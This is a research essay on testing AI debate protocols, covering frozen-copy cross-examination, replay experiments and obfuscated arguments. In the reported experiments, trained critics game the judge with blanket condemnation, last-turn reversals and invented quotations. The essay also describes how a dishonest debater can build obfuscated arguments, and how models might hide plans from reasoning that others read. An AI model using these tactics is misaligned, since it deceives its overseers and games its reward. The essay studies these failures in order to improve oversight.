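Reading time has the same effect, which grows quickly as reading takes up more of each turn. Suppose a problem needs 60 minutes of useful work and each player gets a ten-minute turn. If each player spends four minutes reading, the relay takes ten turns, or 100 minutes. If reading takes eight minutes, it takes 30 turns, or five hours. If reading takes all ten, the relay never finishes. A model also has to read the notes after every reset, but it needs only seconds. Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace,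 partly because the 90-second limit had made people frantic.

Practice is harder to classify. A reset model keeps what it learned in training, so participants may practise the task as long as they have not seen the question. Beginners make a protocol look worse. Relay players, for example, usually needed several attempts to learn to prepare the work for the next player. But practice can make a protocol look better, because people learn tricks that work only on the test material. Ought found that many of its participants' strategies were too specific to album reviews and the rules of the game to be useful elsewhere.

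Using different people can also hide a weakness of copies. If seven people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. Seven copies of one model may all misread a sentence in the same way, and if they always agree, their majority vote is still right only 70% of the time. Real copies would probably fall between these figures.

| Difference from a reset model | Effect on the protocol's result | What the experimenter can do |
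|---|---|---|
| Skill varies between people | Worse | First have each person solve a similar problem alone, and exclude those who can't |
| People use words differently | Worse | Agree on a glossary that does not reveal the question |
| Reading takes up much of each turn | Worse | Limit the text instead of the time, or don't count reading time |
| Participants are new to the task | Worse | Train them on other questions until their results stop improving |
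| Participants learn tricks specific to the material | Better | Test them on a new kind of material |
| Participants remember other parts of the same question | Usually better | Recruit more people, and record which parts each one has seen |
| People make different mistakes | Better, if they vote | Report the accuracy of single workers as well |

Practice can also distort a comparison between two protocols. If the same people try protocol A and then protocol B, what they learned under A improves their results under B. Half of them should therefore start with B.

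An experimenter can estimate how much the substitution matters by running the comparison Ought planned in 2018, in which people in one group each do every part of a question alone and strangers in another group split the parts between them. Someone working alone remembers too much but uses words consistently, while the strangers remember nothing of the other parts but vary in skill and vocabulary. A reset model would probably do better than the strangers and worse than the person working alone, unless the strangers gain a lot from making different mistakes. If the two groups do about equally well, replacing resets with new people has probably changed little.

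If the people working alone do much better than the strangers in the relay, the experimenter needs to know whether forgetting or the differences between people caused the gap. Goldhaber compared the relay to leaving a project for a week and returning to one's own notes. A third group could do that, with a week or more between parts. Their memories would fade only partly, but their skills and vocabulary would stay almost the same. If they did nearly as well as the people who worked without a break, and far better than the strangers, most of the loss would probably come from using different people.

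## Repeated questioning, exact replay and speed

A participant who has answered one question is no longer fresh, which is a problem for cross-examination because the rule lets a debater put the same question to about ten frozen copies. A model's operator can run ten copies at almost no cost, but an experimenter has to recruit ten more people.

### What ten askings can show

Suppose each copy of a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of contradicting the debater's story. If the answers are independent, asking ten copies produces at least one contradiction with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. Honest copies also make mistakes, for example by misreading the question. If each has a 2% chance of making one, asking ten copies produces at least one mistake with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18%.

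The last column of the table assumes that the debater was equally likely to be honest or dishonest beforehand.

| Times asked | Chance of a contradiction if dishonest | Chance of a contradiction if honest | Chance that a debater who contradicts itself is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 78% |
| 30 | 96% | 45% | 68% |

Repeating a question more times catches more dishonest debaters, but each contradiction is then weaker evidence of dishonesty. The judge cannot allow for this, because Barnes and colleagues let the questioner choose which answer to show. When a question is asked ten times, the judge can be shown the one answer that conflicts and none of the nine that agreed, so an honest debater's slip looks the same as an answer chosen by coin toss. A dishonest debater can exploit this by asking an honest opponent about five points ten times each, which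 turns up at least one slip 64% of the time.

Showing the judge the full count removes most of the problem and adds only one line to read. A rule that counts a debater as inconsistent only after two contradictions in ten answers flags 26% of dishonest debaters and under 2% of honest ones. Requiring three contradictions in thirty answers flags 59% of dishonest debaters and about 2% of honest ones.

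In a human version, ten separated teammates would answer each question in place of the ten copies. If each side may ask three questions and each teammate answers only one, a debate needs 60 teammates as well as the two debaters, whereas Michael and colleagues ran their whole study with 19 people.

Teammates also disagree more often than copies do. Under the invented rates from the pilot study of team debates, an honest debater and a partner disagree 12% of the time, and a dishonest pair 45%. With ten teammates, at least one will contradict an honest debater 72% of the time. If the questioner picks out a contradiction from those ten answers, the chance that the debater is dishonest is 58%, compared with 79% when there is only one teammate to ask, so repeating the question makes a contradiction weaker evidence of dishonesty.

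The test works better with a small team and a minimum number of contradictions. If a debater fails when at least two of three teammates contradict them, the test catches 43% of dishonest debaters and wrongly fails 4% of honest ones, and 91% of the debaters who fail are dishonest. These figures assume that teammates make mistakes independently. Teammates who trained together may all misunderstand the same sentence, so the experimenter should measure how often several of them disagree with the debater at once.

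### Changing one message and running the debate again

With AI debaters, an experimenter can rewind a debate to just before any message, change that message and run the rest again. Everything else starts out the same, so a consistent difference in the verdict must come from the change. Model outputs are partly random, so the experimenter still has to run each version several times or fix the random seed.

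A changed message can affect the verdict directly, by influencing the judge, and indirectly, by changing what the opponent writes next. An experimenter can measure the direct effect without replay by editing one line of a finished transcript and showing the original and edited versions to different judges. This works equally well for debates between people. Only replay can show what the opponent would have written instead, and a human opponent can't be replayed because they remember the original message and have already answered it.

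Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the direct influence in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used AI-written debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a weakness in human judgement, adding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. They left the other side's turns unchanged.

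Each of 369 people judged one debate. Across all four kinds of rewriting, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for each kind ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had planned for only about 80 judges per kind. An 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift for a single kind would take about 260 judges, or over 1,000 for all four kinds.

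That design already reduces the number of judges needed, because Liu and colleagues applied each kind of rewriting sometimes to one side and sometimes to the other, which doubles the difference between the groups. Simply comparing an original debate with an altered one takes about 350 judges per version to detect a rise in one side's share of the verdicts from 60% to 70%, and about 1,470 per version to detect a rise to 65%.

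Replay needs far fewer verdicts if the experimenter can also reset the judge. In an invented example, changing a message turns 12% of verdicts towards the side that sent it and 2% away from it, a net shift of ten percentage points. Because the same judge decides both versions, about 110 replayed debates are enough to detect this shift, whereas the group comparison needs 700 people. This works only with AI judges, because a human judge remembers the first version. With human judges, an experimenter can get part of the benefit by having each person judge several different debates, some of them altered, which reduces the effect of differences between people.

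Because the replies were left unchanged, the opponent never had a chance to object to the jargon or point out the fallacy, which debate relies on an opponent to do. The 8.6-point shift might be smaller in a live debate. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away, so ordinary bad rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect.

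Replay could also help explain Liu and colleagues' result on speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and they never swapped the order within a story. The first speaker may have done better because of the order, or because it had the stronger case in all four stories. Running each debate again with the order reversed would separate the two explanations.

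Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a form of replay on a much larger scale in 2026. For each question, it had a model write 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. All the critiques of one solution start from the same point, so a difference in the judge's scores comes from the critiques. This let the researchers compare an ordinary critique with the most damaging of ten. Choosing the most damaging one made little difference to the accuracy of the winning solutions, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

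The method takes about 52,500 model calls per question and costs roughly $500. People would need nearly 1,400 hours to write the same number of texts for one question, assuming each text took 95 seconds, the time Hackenburg and colleagues' elite debaters needed for a short reply. This would cost about $42,000 at the $30 an hour that Barnes offered her honest debaters. The writers would also remember their earlier critiques, so the experimenter still would not get 50 independent attempts.

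### Giving people enough time to lie

Slowness mainly handicaps the dishonest debater, who has to invent details. In an example from Irving and colleagues' photograph game, Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle of the picture contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else to explain why it doesn't.

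To be fair to the liar, Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information. But the experimenter has to guess how much time to allow, and the result may depend on that guess. Running the game at two or three speeds would show whether it does. If the honest player wins 90% of fast games and 60% of slow ones, most of honesty's apparent advantage in the fast games comes from their speed.

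Preparation time serves the same purpose for longer debates. A dishonest debater with a week to work on one question can plan answers to the obvious objections, as a fast model could do during the debate. The honest debater also needs this time. Barnes and Christiano published part of an honest argument about icebergs and noted that the honest side would probably lose at one point because the argument's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available.

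Length limits differ because they restrict the AI instead of helping the person. Irving and colleagues limited the length of statements in their original design, so a human experiment with short turns can test that design fairly, but its result does not carry over to a debate without limits. Kenton and colleagues found in early training runs that a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge model favoured long text. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues warn that a critic with so little space may be unable to explain a subtle error.

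Skilled opponents can make up for some of the difference in ability. In August 2020, Barnes sought volunteers who understood physics well to play the dishonest debater. The questions were mostly harder ones from *Thinking Physics*, with some probability and statistics puzzles. Judges had five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes planned to start with a few volunteers and fix any flaws in the experiment itself. If the debate rules then held up, the team would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

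The plan gave the two sides unequal practice. The honest debaters would ideally get at least 40 hours of paid training over two months, while the advertisement offered the dishonest players neither training nor a wage. Barnes wanted to know whether an honest debater who understood the answer and had practised a little would win. But if the honest side won, its extra training might be the reason. Giving both sides equal practice, or having the same people switch sides between questions, would remove this doubt.

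### Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

The OpenAI team found its most serious problem, the obfuscated argument, through its own practice. This is a long argument for a wrong answer in which a few steps are false, but neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the false steps.

Barnes found an early case while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue step by step that one pipe squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but in the honest role she could not point to the mistake.

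In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published a method for building such arguments. In its simplest form, the dishonest debater wants to prove a false claim F and picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. The debater then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which assertion is false. The dishonest debater can split each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four steps, only one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to attack each time will reach the false step about once in 1,024 debates.

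The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. They argue for the claim, use it to support their answer, and repeat the process. Eventually they either are defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

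Questioning frozen copies exposes a debater who keeps changing the meaning of a claim. It does not help here, because this debater can define every term, answer every question consistently however often it is repeated, and truthfully deny knowing of any flaw.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had more than 20 steps, even with most of the argument still unwritten. In one, the debaters' confidence in a final step never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win. A dishonest opponent can also claim that an honest argument hides a flaw somewhere, and the judge then hears the same dispute with the roles reversed.

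Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They did not report how often such arguments won. Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone who practised would become good at it. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically, and that models might be able to use the strategy even though people are not naturally very good at it.

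If that is right, a human experiment in which nobody produces an obfuscated argument is weak evidence about AI debaters. A successful obfuscated argument is more informative, since it proves that the rules allow the trick. Filan suggested in the same interview that if people can break a protocol, an AI definitely could. This is too strong for obfuscated arguments, because the honest AI would also be more capable than the honest person and might find a flaw that a physicist missed in an afternoon. The trick works for AI debaters only if building such arguments stays easier than searching them for flaws. Barnes and Christiano thought it would, at least for arguments that are large compared with the computing power used in training, but they expected to learn more from theory and from experiments with models than from further human debates.

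*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has since given a partial theoretical answer. In its protocol, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to point to a probability that is wrong. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by hiding a mistake from everyone, including itself. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this protocol avoids obfuscated arguments for problems whose division into parts is stable enough, which leaves the other problems open.

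### What a critic learned from thousands of debates

The OpenAI team found obfuscated arguments when people played the debaters. Training instead finds a model's best tactics by running huge numbers of debates and rewarding whatever wins. In an experiment published in July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both sides of debates about competition mathematics. A proposer offers a solution and a critic attacks it. In the longer version, the proposer then replies and the critic responds last.

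One set of runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, as the judge. Another used the same Qwen model that the debaters started from. The researchers measured how often the proposer's solutions were correct, how often the judge's verdicts were correct, and how often the judge rejected a correct solution.

The solutions became more accurate in every run. But in the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of right verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to say in its first turn that a solution appeared correct, then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With the Qwen judge, the share of right verdicts fell more slowly and by less. Each result comes from a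 single training run, but the transcripts leave little doubt about the critic's tactics.

Fifty training steps contained 25,600 debates. A few human debates could have revealed the loophole, because anyone who reads the rules can see that the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution and that nobody can answer the critic's final turn. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had worried that the last speaker would have an advantage, which was one reason they made debaters write at the same time. A person hired to win as critic by any means would probably have tried a late reversal within a few games.

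The usual instructions in human experiments would have hidden this result, because they generally assign one debater to be honest, and an honest critic who receives a correct solution will say that it is correct. To reproduce the incentive in the July experiment, the experimenter would have to pay critics only for rejections, give them correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and let them practise against the same kind of judge.

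A few debates would also not have shown how much damage the tactic does. Telling a judge who wrongly rejects 30% of correct solutions from one who wrongly rejects 10% takes about 60 correct solutions per condition. People might resist the tactic better than Llama did, because someone who judges 20 debates will notice that the critic condemns everything, which a model judge that starts afresh each time cannot do. No number of debates between people could have shown that the solutions would keep improving while the verdicts got worse, because that depends on how training changes the proposer.

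Kenton and colleagues also found that training can override a model's instructions. They told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and told another to make the strongest case against every solution. Both received the same reward for persuading the judge, and after training both attacked skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers also weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. A human critic given the first set of instructions would probably have followed them to the end of the experiment.

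## Running the feature on language models instead

With a language model, an experimenter can make a frozen copy by deleting text, because the model produces each reply from the text it receives and keeps nothing between calls. To question Alice as she was in round two, the experimenter sends the model the debate up to the end of her round-two statement and adds the question.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination in much this way. One debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate and asks it whether a proposition is true or false. The opponent is then penalized if it contradicts that answer. Erasing the whole debate works for a proposition that makes sense by itself, such as whether losing air changes the iceberg's weight. But a copy that has to explain what Alice meant by "displacement" needs her statement and the text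 before it.

### Cross-examining one claim

Suppose one model plays both Alice and Bob, and Alice argues that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. Cross-examining that claim takes six steps:

1. When Alice makes the statement, a program saves everything the model had received, its private reasoning, the statement itself, the model version and the settings.
2. Later, Bob picks the statement and writes a question: does "the iceberg's displacement" cover the ice alone, or the ice and the air?
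3. The program restores the saved text. It leaves out everything that came later, and whatever Bob was writing at the same time as Alice.
4. The program adds the question and sends the result to the model in ten separate calls, so that no copy sees another's answer.
5. A grader who has not read the debate sorts the answers into "ice alone", "ice and air" and "neither".
6. Bob reads the answers and chooses his attack. The judge sees the answer he quotes and the full count, such as eight out of ten for the ice alone.

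The restored text has to include the instruction that assigned Alice her side. Without it, the experimenter would be asking a neutral model what the sentence means. The answer might help the judge, but Alice could disown it. The experimenter also has to close any other channel between the copies, such as a feature that saves notes from one conversation to the next.

### Choosing the settings

Most models have a randomness setting, usually called temperature. At zero, the model picks its most likely next word every time, so asking ten copies is hardly better than asking one. Suppose that at temperature 1, a copy answers "ice alone" 60% of the time and "ice and air" 40% of the time. Ten copies will then all agree less than 1% of the time. At 0.2, which *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used for its GPT-4o debaters, the split becomes about 88% to 12% if the answer depends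 on a single word. All ten copies then agree 29% of the time, even though Alice never settled on a meaning. The copies should run at the same temperature as the debater, and it should not be very low.

Barnes and colleagues suggested asking ten times, but model calls are cheap enough to ask a hundred times. It matters more that the experimenter fixes the number beforehand, so that Bob cannot keep asking until an honest copy makes a mistake.

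Many models write private reasoning before they reply, so the experimenter has to decide whether a copy may read the reasoning Alice wrote before her statement. The original rule calls for a copy of the debater as it was right after writing the statement, which would include the reasoning. If Alice wrote in her reasoning that she meant only the ice, every copy can read that, and an honest Alice will seldom contradict herself. Copies that see only the public statement have to infer what she meant, as Anna did in the teams of two, and will disagree more often.

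A dishonest Alice can also use the reasoning to leave instructions for her copies. Telling them to keep to one meaning does no harm, because the rule is supposed to make her commit to one, but telling them to say that neither description is right is more of a problem. Experimenters should therefore read a sample of the reasoning and count how often Alice uses it to plan for questioning.

The grader should compare what the answers imply as well as their wording. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that debating models can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasoning behind it, and it proposes a protocol in which each model pairs its claims with grounds. It would help here if each copy similarly added a sentence saying whether, on its reading, a rise in displacement would make the water spill. If two copies both answer "ice alone" but disagree about the spilling, Bob still does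 not know which step to attack. A separate model can sort the answers if people check a sample of its decisions.

### Experiments that came close

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) used cross-examination to catch factual errors. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, such as that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. Another model, the examiner, questions it over a few turns and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. When GPT-3 played both roles on a set of real users' questions, the examiner caught 67% of the false claims, and about 70% of the claims it rejected were false. These figures rose to 77% and 79% when Cohen and colleagues ran three examinations per claim and rejected the claim only if at least two found it incorrect.

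The examinee's prompts included its claim and its earlier answers, so it could keep its answers consistent. The three-examination version comes closer to questioning copies, since the examinee in one examination could not see the others. But the examinee had no opponent to deceive, so a contradiction was a sign that it did not know the answer. Two years later, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) still used this work as its example of cross-examination.

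In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, question two GPT-4o models, neither of which saw its conversation with the other. The weaker model had to judge whether a solution to a programming task contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, it was around 11% more accurate than a model trained to judge alone.

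The weaker model gained about as much from questioning a single GPT-4o as from questioning two separated ones, so separation added little to average accuracy. Separation did help with persistent errors, as the version with two separated models left the fewest solutions that the weaker model misjudged in all ten attempts. Part of the lead over the lone judge came from a fault in the training method, and correcting it made the lone judge much more accurate. Each GPT-4o model remembered its own conversation, so the experiment tested keeping the models separate and did not involve rewinding.

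*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on lie detection, asked a model multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept only those that got the same letter in all ten runs. It then asked them again with a hint that could change the answer, and followed up with "Would you have given the same answer without outside help?" The cut-off is real because the neutral runs never contained the hint, so they show what the model would have answered without it, whatever the model says afterwards. An experimenter could use frozen copies in the same way to check Alice's claim that she had meant "ice and air" all along. However, each neutral run is a new conversation, not an earlier point in the same one. It also shows what the model believes about a fact, while Bob needs to know what Alice meant by a phrase.

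Recent debate experiments have not let anyone question a frozen copy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges could question either debater in each of three rounds, but the live debater answered. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) showed each model all the earlier rounds and hid only the opponent's current speech. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with shortened ones, consultancy and a judge who reads no arguments, and no condition involves a copy. Holland and colleagues call Bob a "cross-examiner", but he can only accept or challenge a probability that Alice states.

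Carro and colleagues imposed a line of reasoning on each debater, partly to stop debaters from exploiting loose wording, so their human judges probably rarely faced the problem that frozen copies are meant to solve.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of human-judged debate with and without frozen-copy questioning. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, says it would be interesting to revisit Barnes's approach with today's models.

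### Contradictions that come from chance

Models vary their answers at random, so they have an honest inconsistency rate too. An experimenter can measure it by cross-examining honest debaters with the same kinds of questions and the same settings. The ten-out-of-ten rule in *Telling FIBS* is weaker than it seems, because a model that gives the same letter 90% of the time still passes it 35% of the time. It would also be the wrong filter for a debate, because dropping every term on which copies disagree would remove the ambiguous terms that cross-examination is meant to handle.

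Even a real contradiction is weak evidence of a model's inclinations if the experimenter told it to defend the wrong answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that apparent deception may be role-play or an attempt to follow instructions. This hardly affects a test of the debate rule, which measures whether judges can recognize a bad argument, but it would matter to someone using the same contradictions as evidence that the model tends to lie.

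### Copies that agree without communicating

Copies of a model can match their answers without preparation, unlike two people in separate rooms, because they have the same training, read the same text and tend to reason alike. This is often harmless. If all ten copies settle on "ice alone" before Bob attacks, for example, Alice is committed to that answer and Bob knows which step to dispute.

The copies may fail to show that Alice changed her meaning if Bob questions them after he has already attacked her claim. Suppose he disputes that displacement increases, and his question to the copies focuses on the increase. All ten can infer what he is disputing and answer "ice alone", which makes the claim true. The live Alice gives the same answer, so she looks consistent. If the question had focused on the spilling, all ten might have answered "ice and air".

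To prevent this, someone who has not seen the attack could reword Bob's question. The experimenter can also test for it by asking ten copies a version of the question that hints at the increase, and asking ten other copies a version that hints at the spilling. If the answers change with the hint, Bob can show the judge both sets of answers.

Copies may also share a mistaken belief. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of examinations and found that when the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had usually given other wrong answers too. They suspect that the model had learned a consistent set of false facts. Asking more copies would not expose such an error. Bob would have to know the truth himself or find a source that contradicts the copies.

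### Whether Bob knows what Alice is thinking

The theoretical case for cross-examination also requires Bob to know how Alice's copies would answer. One reader of Barnes and colleagues doubted that using the same model for both debaters would ensure this. He imagined racing a copy of himself, with each solving a different puzzle. Even if both could see both puzzles, each would work only on his own and never learn the other's solution.

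Christiano and Barnes's side of the discussion replied that the debaters could share activations as well as weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. One network would do the computation for both debaters, with two separate outputs on top of it or, more realistically, one output that the system queries twice. The reply expressed a fair amount of uncertainty about such details.

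This answers the objection only if the important thinking happens in the shared network. A model that writes out private reasoning does some of its thinking in text, separately for each side, so Bob would also have to read Alice's reasoning. An experimenter who can save that reasoning can paste it into Bob's input, whereas sharing activations requires access to the model's internals. But if training rewards Alice for winning while Bob reads her reasoning, she may learn to stop writing her plans there.

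An experiment in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) suggests that a model can be bad at predicting its own behaviour. Researchers showed a model two of its own responses to the same scenario, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive, and asked which it would give. On one dataset, two models chose the flagged response at most 8% of the time, although they had written both. Their choices may be reasonable if they rarely write deceptive responses, but Bob has to anticipate those responses.

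Bob can do without this knowledge unless Alice's argument leaves too many points open for him to ask about each one.

### Debaters that do not exploit the ambiguity

Questioning a debater's copies will look useless if the dishonest debater never exploits an ambiguous claim. Early models could barely debate. Anthropic's debate update from autumn 2023 says that models in earlier trials had failed to engage with their opponents, so the researchers had each debater write one argument without seeing the other side's.

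With current models, willingness is probably the greater obstacle. David Africa, a former competitive debater, wrote in a reply to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that AI debaters tend to be too sycophantic and eager to agree. One way around this is the prompt in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), which tells each debater to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make its assigned answer right. An experimenter could give the dishonest debater a similar instruction about the claims in its own argument.

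A pilot should count how often Alice defends two readings of the same claim. Suppose judges are right in 90% of the debates where she keeps to one meaning and in none of the debates where she switches. Suppose also that questioning copies raises their accuracy in the switching debates to 80%.

| Share of debates in which Alice switches | Accuracy without copies | Accuracy with copies | Debates needed per condition |
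|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 89% | About 310 |
| 40% | 54% | 86% | About 30 |

The last column gives the number of debates, each with its own judge, needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a more cunning Alice, the experiment needs about a tenth as many.

### AI debaters with human judges

An experiment with AI debaters and human judges tests frozen copies better than an all-human experiment does. The copies are real, so a poor result cannot come from a partner who misunderstood Alice or a debater who remembered an abandoned line of argument. The judges are still people, so the experiment can show whether people follow a dispute about meaning. Africa also noted that debate protocols try to use self-play, in which a model debates itself, and that people cannot do this well.

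The mixed design also allows a closer comparison, because the experimenter can replay a debate. A program can stop a debate just after Alice's ambiguous statement and continue it three times, once with no questions, once with questions to the live Alice, and once with questions to her frozen copies. Different judges then read each version. Since all three versions share an opening, a hard topic or a weak argument affects them equally. Comparing the last two versions shows how much the copies add beyond ordinary clarifying questions.

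The main loss is the inventiveness of a person determined to win. The OpenAI team discovered evasion and obfuscated arguments by doing the debating themselves, and a model may never try a tactic that its prompt does not suggest. All-human debates are therefore still useful early on, when researchers are looking for loopholes and changing the rules every few days.

A person can also devise the dishonest debater's strategy and leave the debating to a model. They could spend a week studying a question, plan how to switch between two meanings, and write the plan into the dishonest model's instructions. They could then run practice debates, see where the frozen copies reveal the plan, and revise it. The model would still play every turn of the final debate, so the program could copy it at any point. The person should practise with different judges from those who will decide the final debates,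 and the honest debater's instructions should get the same amount of work.

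## How far a ranking obtained with people can be trusted

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped that experiments with people could rank protocols. Such a ranking of two protocols carries over to AI if using people lowers accuracy about equally under both. An experimenter can often tell beforehand whether this is likely by checking which of the protocols need a substitute for something people cannot do.

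### Which protocol needed a substitute

In many comparisons, neither protocol needs a feature that people lack. Examples are debate versus consultancy, and debate with simultaneous versus alternating speeches. The participants may argue worse than an AI would, but they do so under both protocols, and the experimenter does not have to replace any part of either.

In other comparisons, both protocols need the same feature, such as copies. For example, an experimenter might compare a rule that a debater loses after one contradiction from a frozen copy with a rule that requires several. Separated human partners stand in for the copies under both rules, and their misunderstandings lower accuracy under both, though not necessarily by the same amount.

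The comparison that would settle whether frozen copies are worth having is harder to interpret, because only one of the protocols uses them. When an experiment with people compares debate with and without questions to a copy, any fault in the substitute for the copy affects only the debate with those questions.

### How honest disagreement can reverse the result

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two teams of two debate, and each team may put one question to the other team's separated partner. If a partner contradicts one team and not the other, the contradicted team loses. If both teams or neither team is contradicted, the judge decides on the arguments. The example uses three rates:

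- h is the probability that an honest debater and their partner disagree.
- d is the probability that a dishonest debater and their partner disagree.
- a is the probability that the judge is right when deciding on the arguments alone.

Only the dishonest team is exposed with probability d(1 − h), and the judge is then right. Only the honest team is exposed with probability h(1 − d), and the judge is then wrong. In all remaining debates, the judge is right with probability a. The overall accuracy is therefore

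d(1 − h) + a[1 − d(1 − h) − h(1 − d)].

Let a be 70% and d be 50%. Without any questions, judges are right 70% of the time. The table shows how much questioning raises or lowers that accuracy as honest partners disagree more often. The last column gives the number of debates per protocol, each with its own judge, needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 70%.

| Honest partners disagree (h) | Accuracy with questioning | Debates needed per protocol |
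|---|---|---|
| 2% (near-perfect copies) | 84% | About 140 |
| 10% | 80% | About 290 |
| 20% | 75% | About 1,250 |
| 30% | 70% | No difference to detect |
| 40% | 65% | About 1,380 |

Questioning is clearly worth having when the copies are near-perfect. It appears useless when partners disagree 30% of the time and harmful when they disagree 40% of the time, although the rule and the dishonest debater's behaviour are the same in every row. At 20%, the ranking is still correct, but an experiment with 140 debates per protocol would probably fail to detect the difference, and the researcher might then report that frozen copies have no effect.

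When d is 50%, questioning helps only if h is below 1 − a, so the substitute looks worse when judges are better. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges were right 84% of the time without questions. At that accuracy, questioning does harm if partners disagree more than 16% of the time. Disagreement could realistically exceed that limit, since 20% to 40% of truth-tellers looked like liars in the interviews with pairs who had eaten lunch together.

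The same formula shows what can happen when both protocols need copies. Suppose one protocol uses a single partner, and the other uses three and counts a team as exposed only if at least two of them contradict it. With near-perfect copies, the two protocols give 84% and 85%, so the extra copies add little. With partners who disagree 30% of the time, they give 70% and 74%. The order is the same, but the experimenter would conclude that using three partners matters, when it mostly compensates for people being imperfect substitutes for copies.

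The example assumes that contradictions occur independently and that the judge does equally well in all the debates left to decide. Real contradictions will probably cluster in ambiguous debates, which judges also find hard, so the figures show the direction of the error better than its size.

### Debate against consultancy, with people and with models

Researchers have compared debate with consultancy several times using different participants. Neither protocol needs copies, so the ranking of the two should be among the easiest to carry over.

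In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran one-turn and two-turn debates between people about long stories, and the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, but with experienced debaters and as many rounds as the judge wanted. Judges' accuracy was the 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy reported earlier, based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies.

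When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, human judges' accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies. The ranking seems to have disappeared, but the samples are too small to confirm this, since detecting a gap of ten percentage points at this level of accuracy takes about 260 sessions per protocol. The difference between the human and GPT-4 results could also easily be chance. The conditions differed in more than the participants, because the researchers began collecting human debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July.

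There is still good reason to think GPT-4 changed the ranking, because it was bad at lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges of the AI consultant were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Its poor lying made consultancy look better, and its poor use of evidence made debate less effective. So participants' abilities can favour one protocol even when neither protocol needs a substitute.

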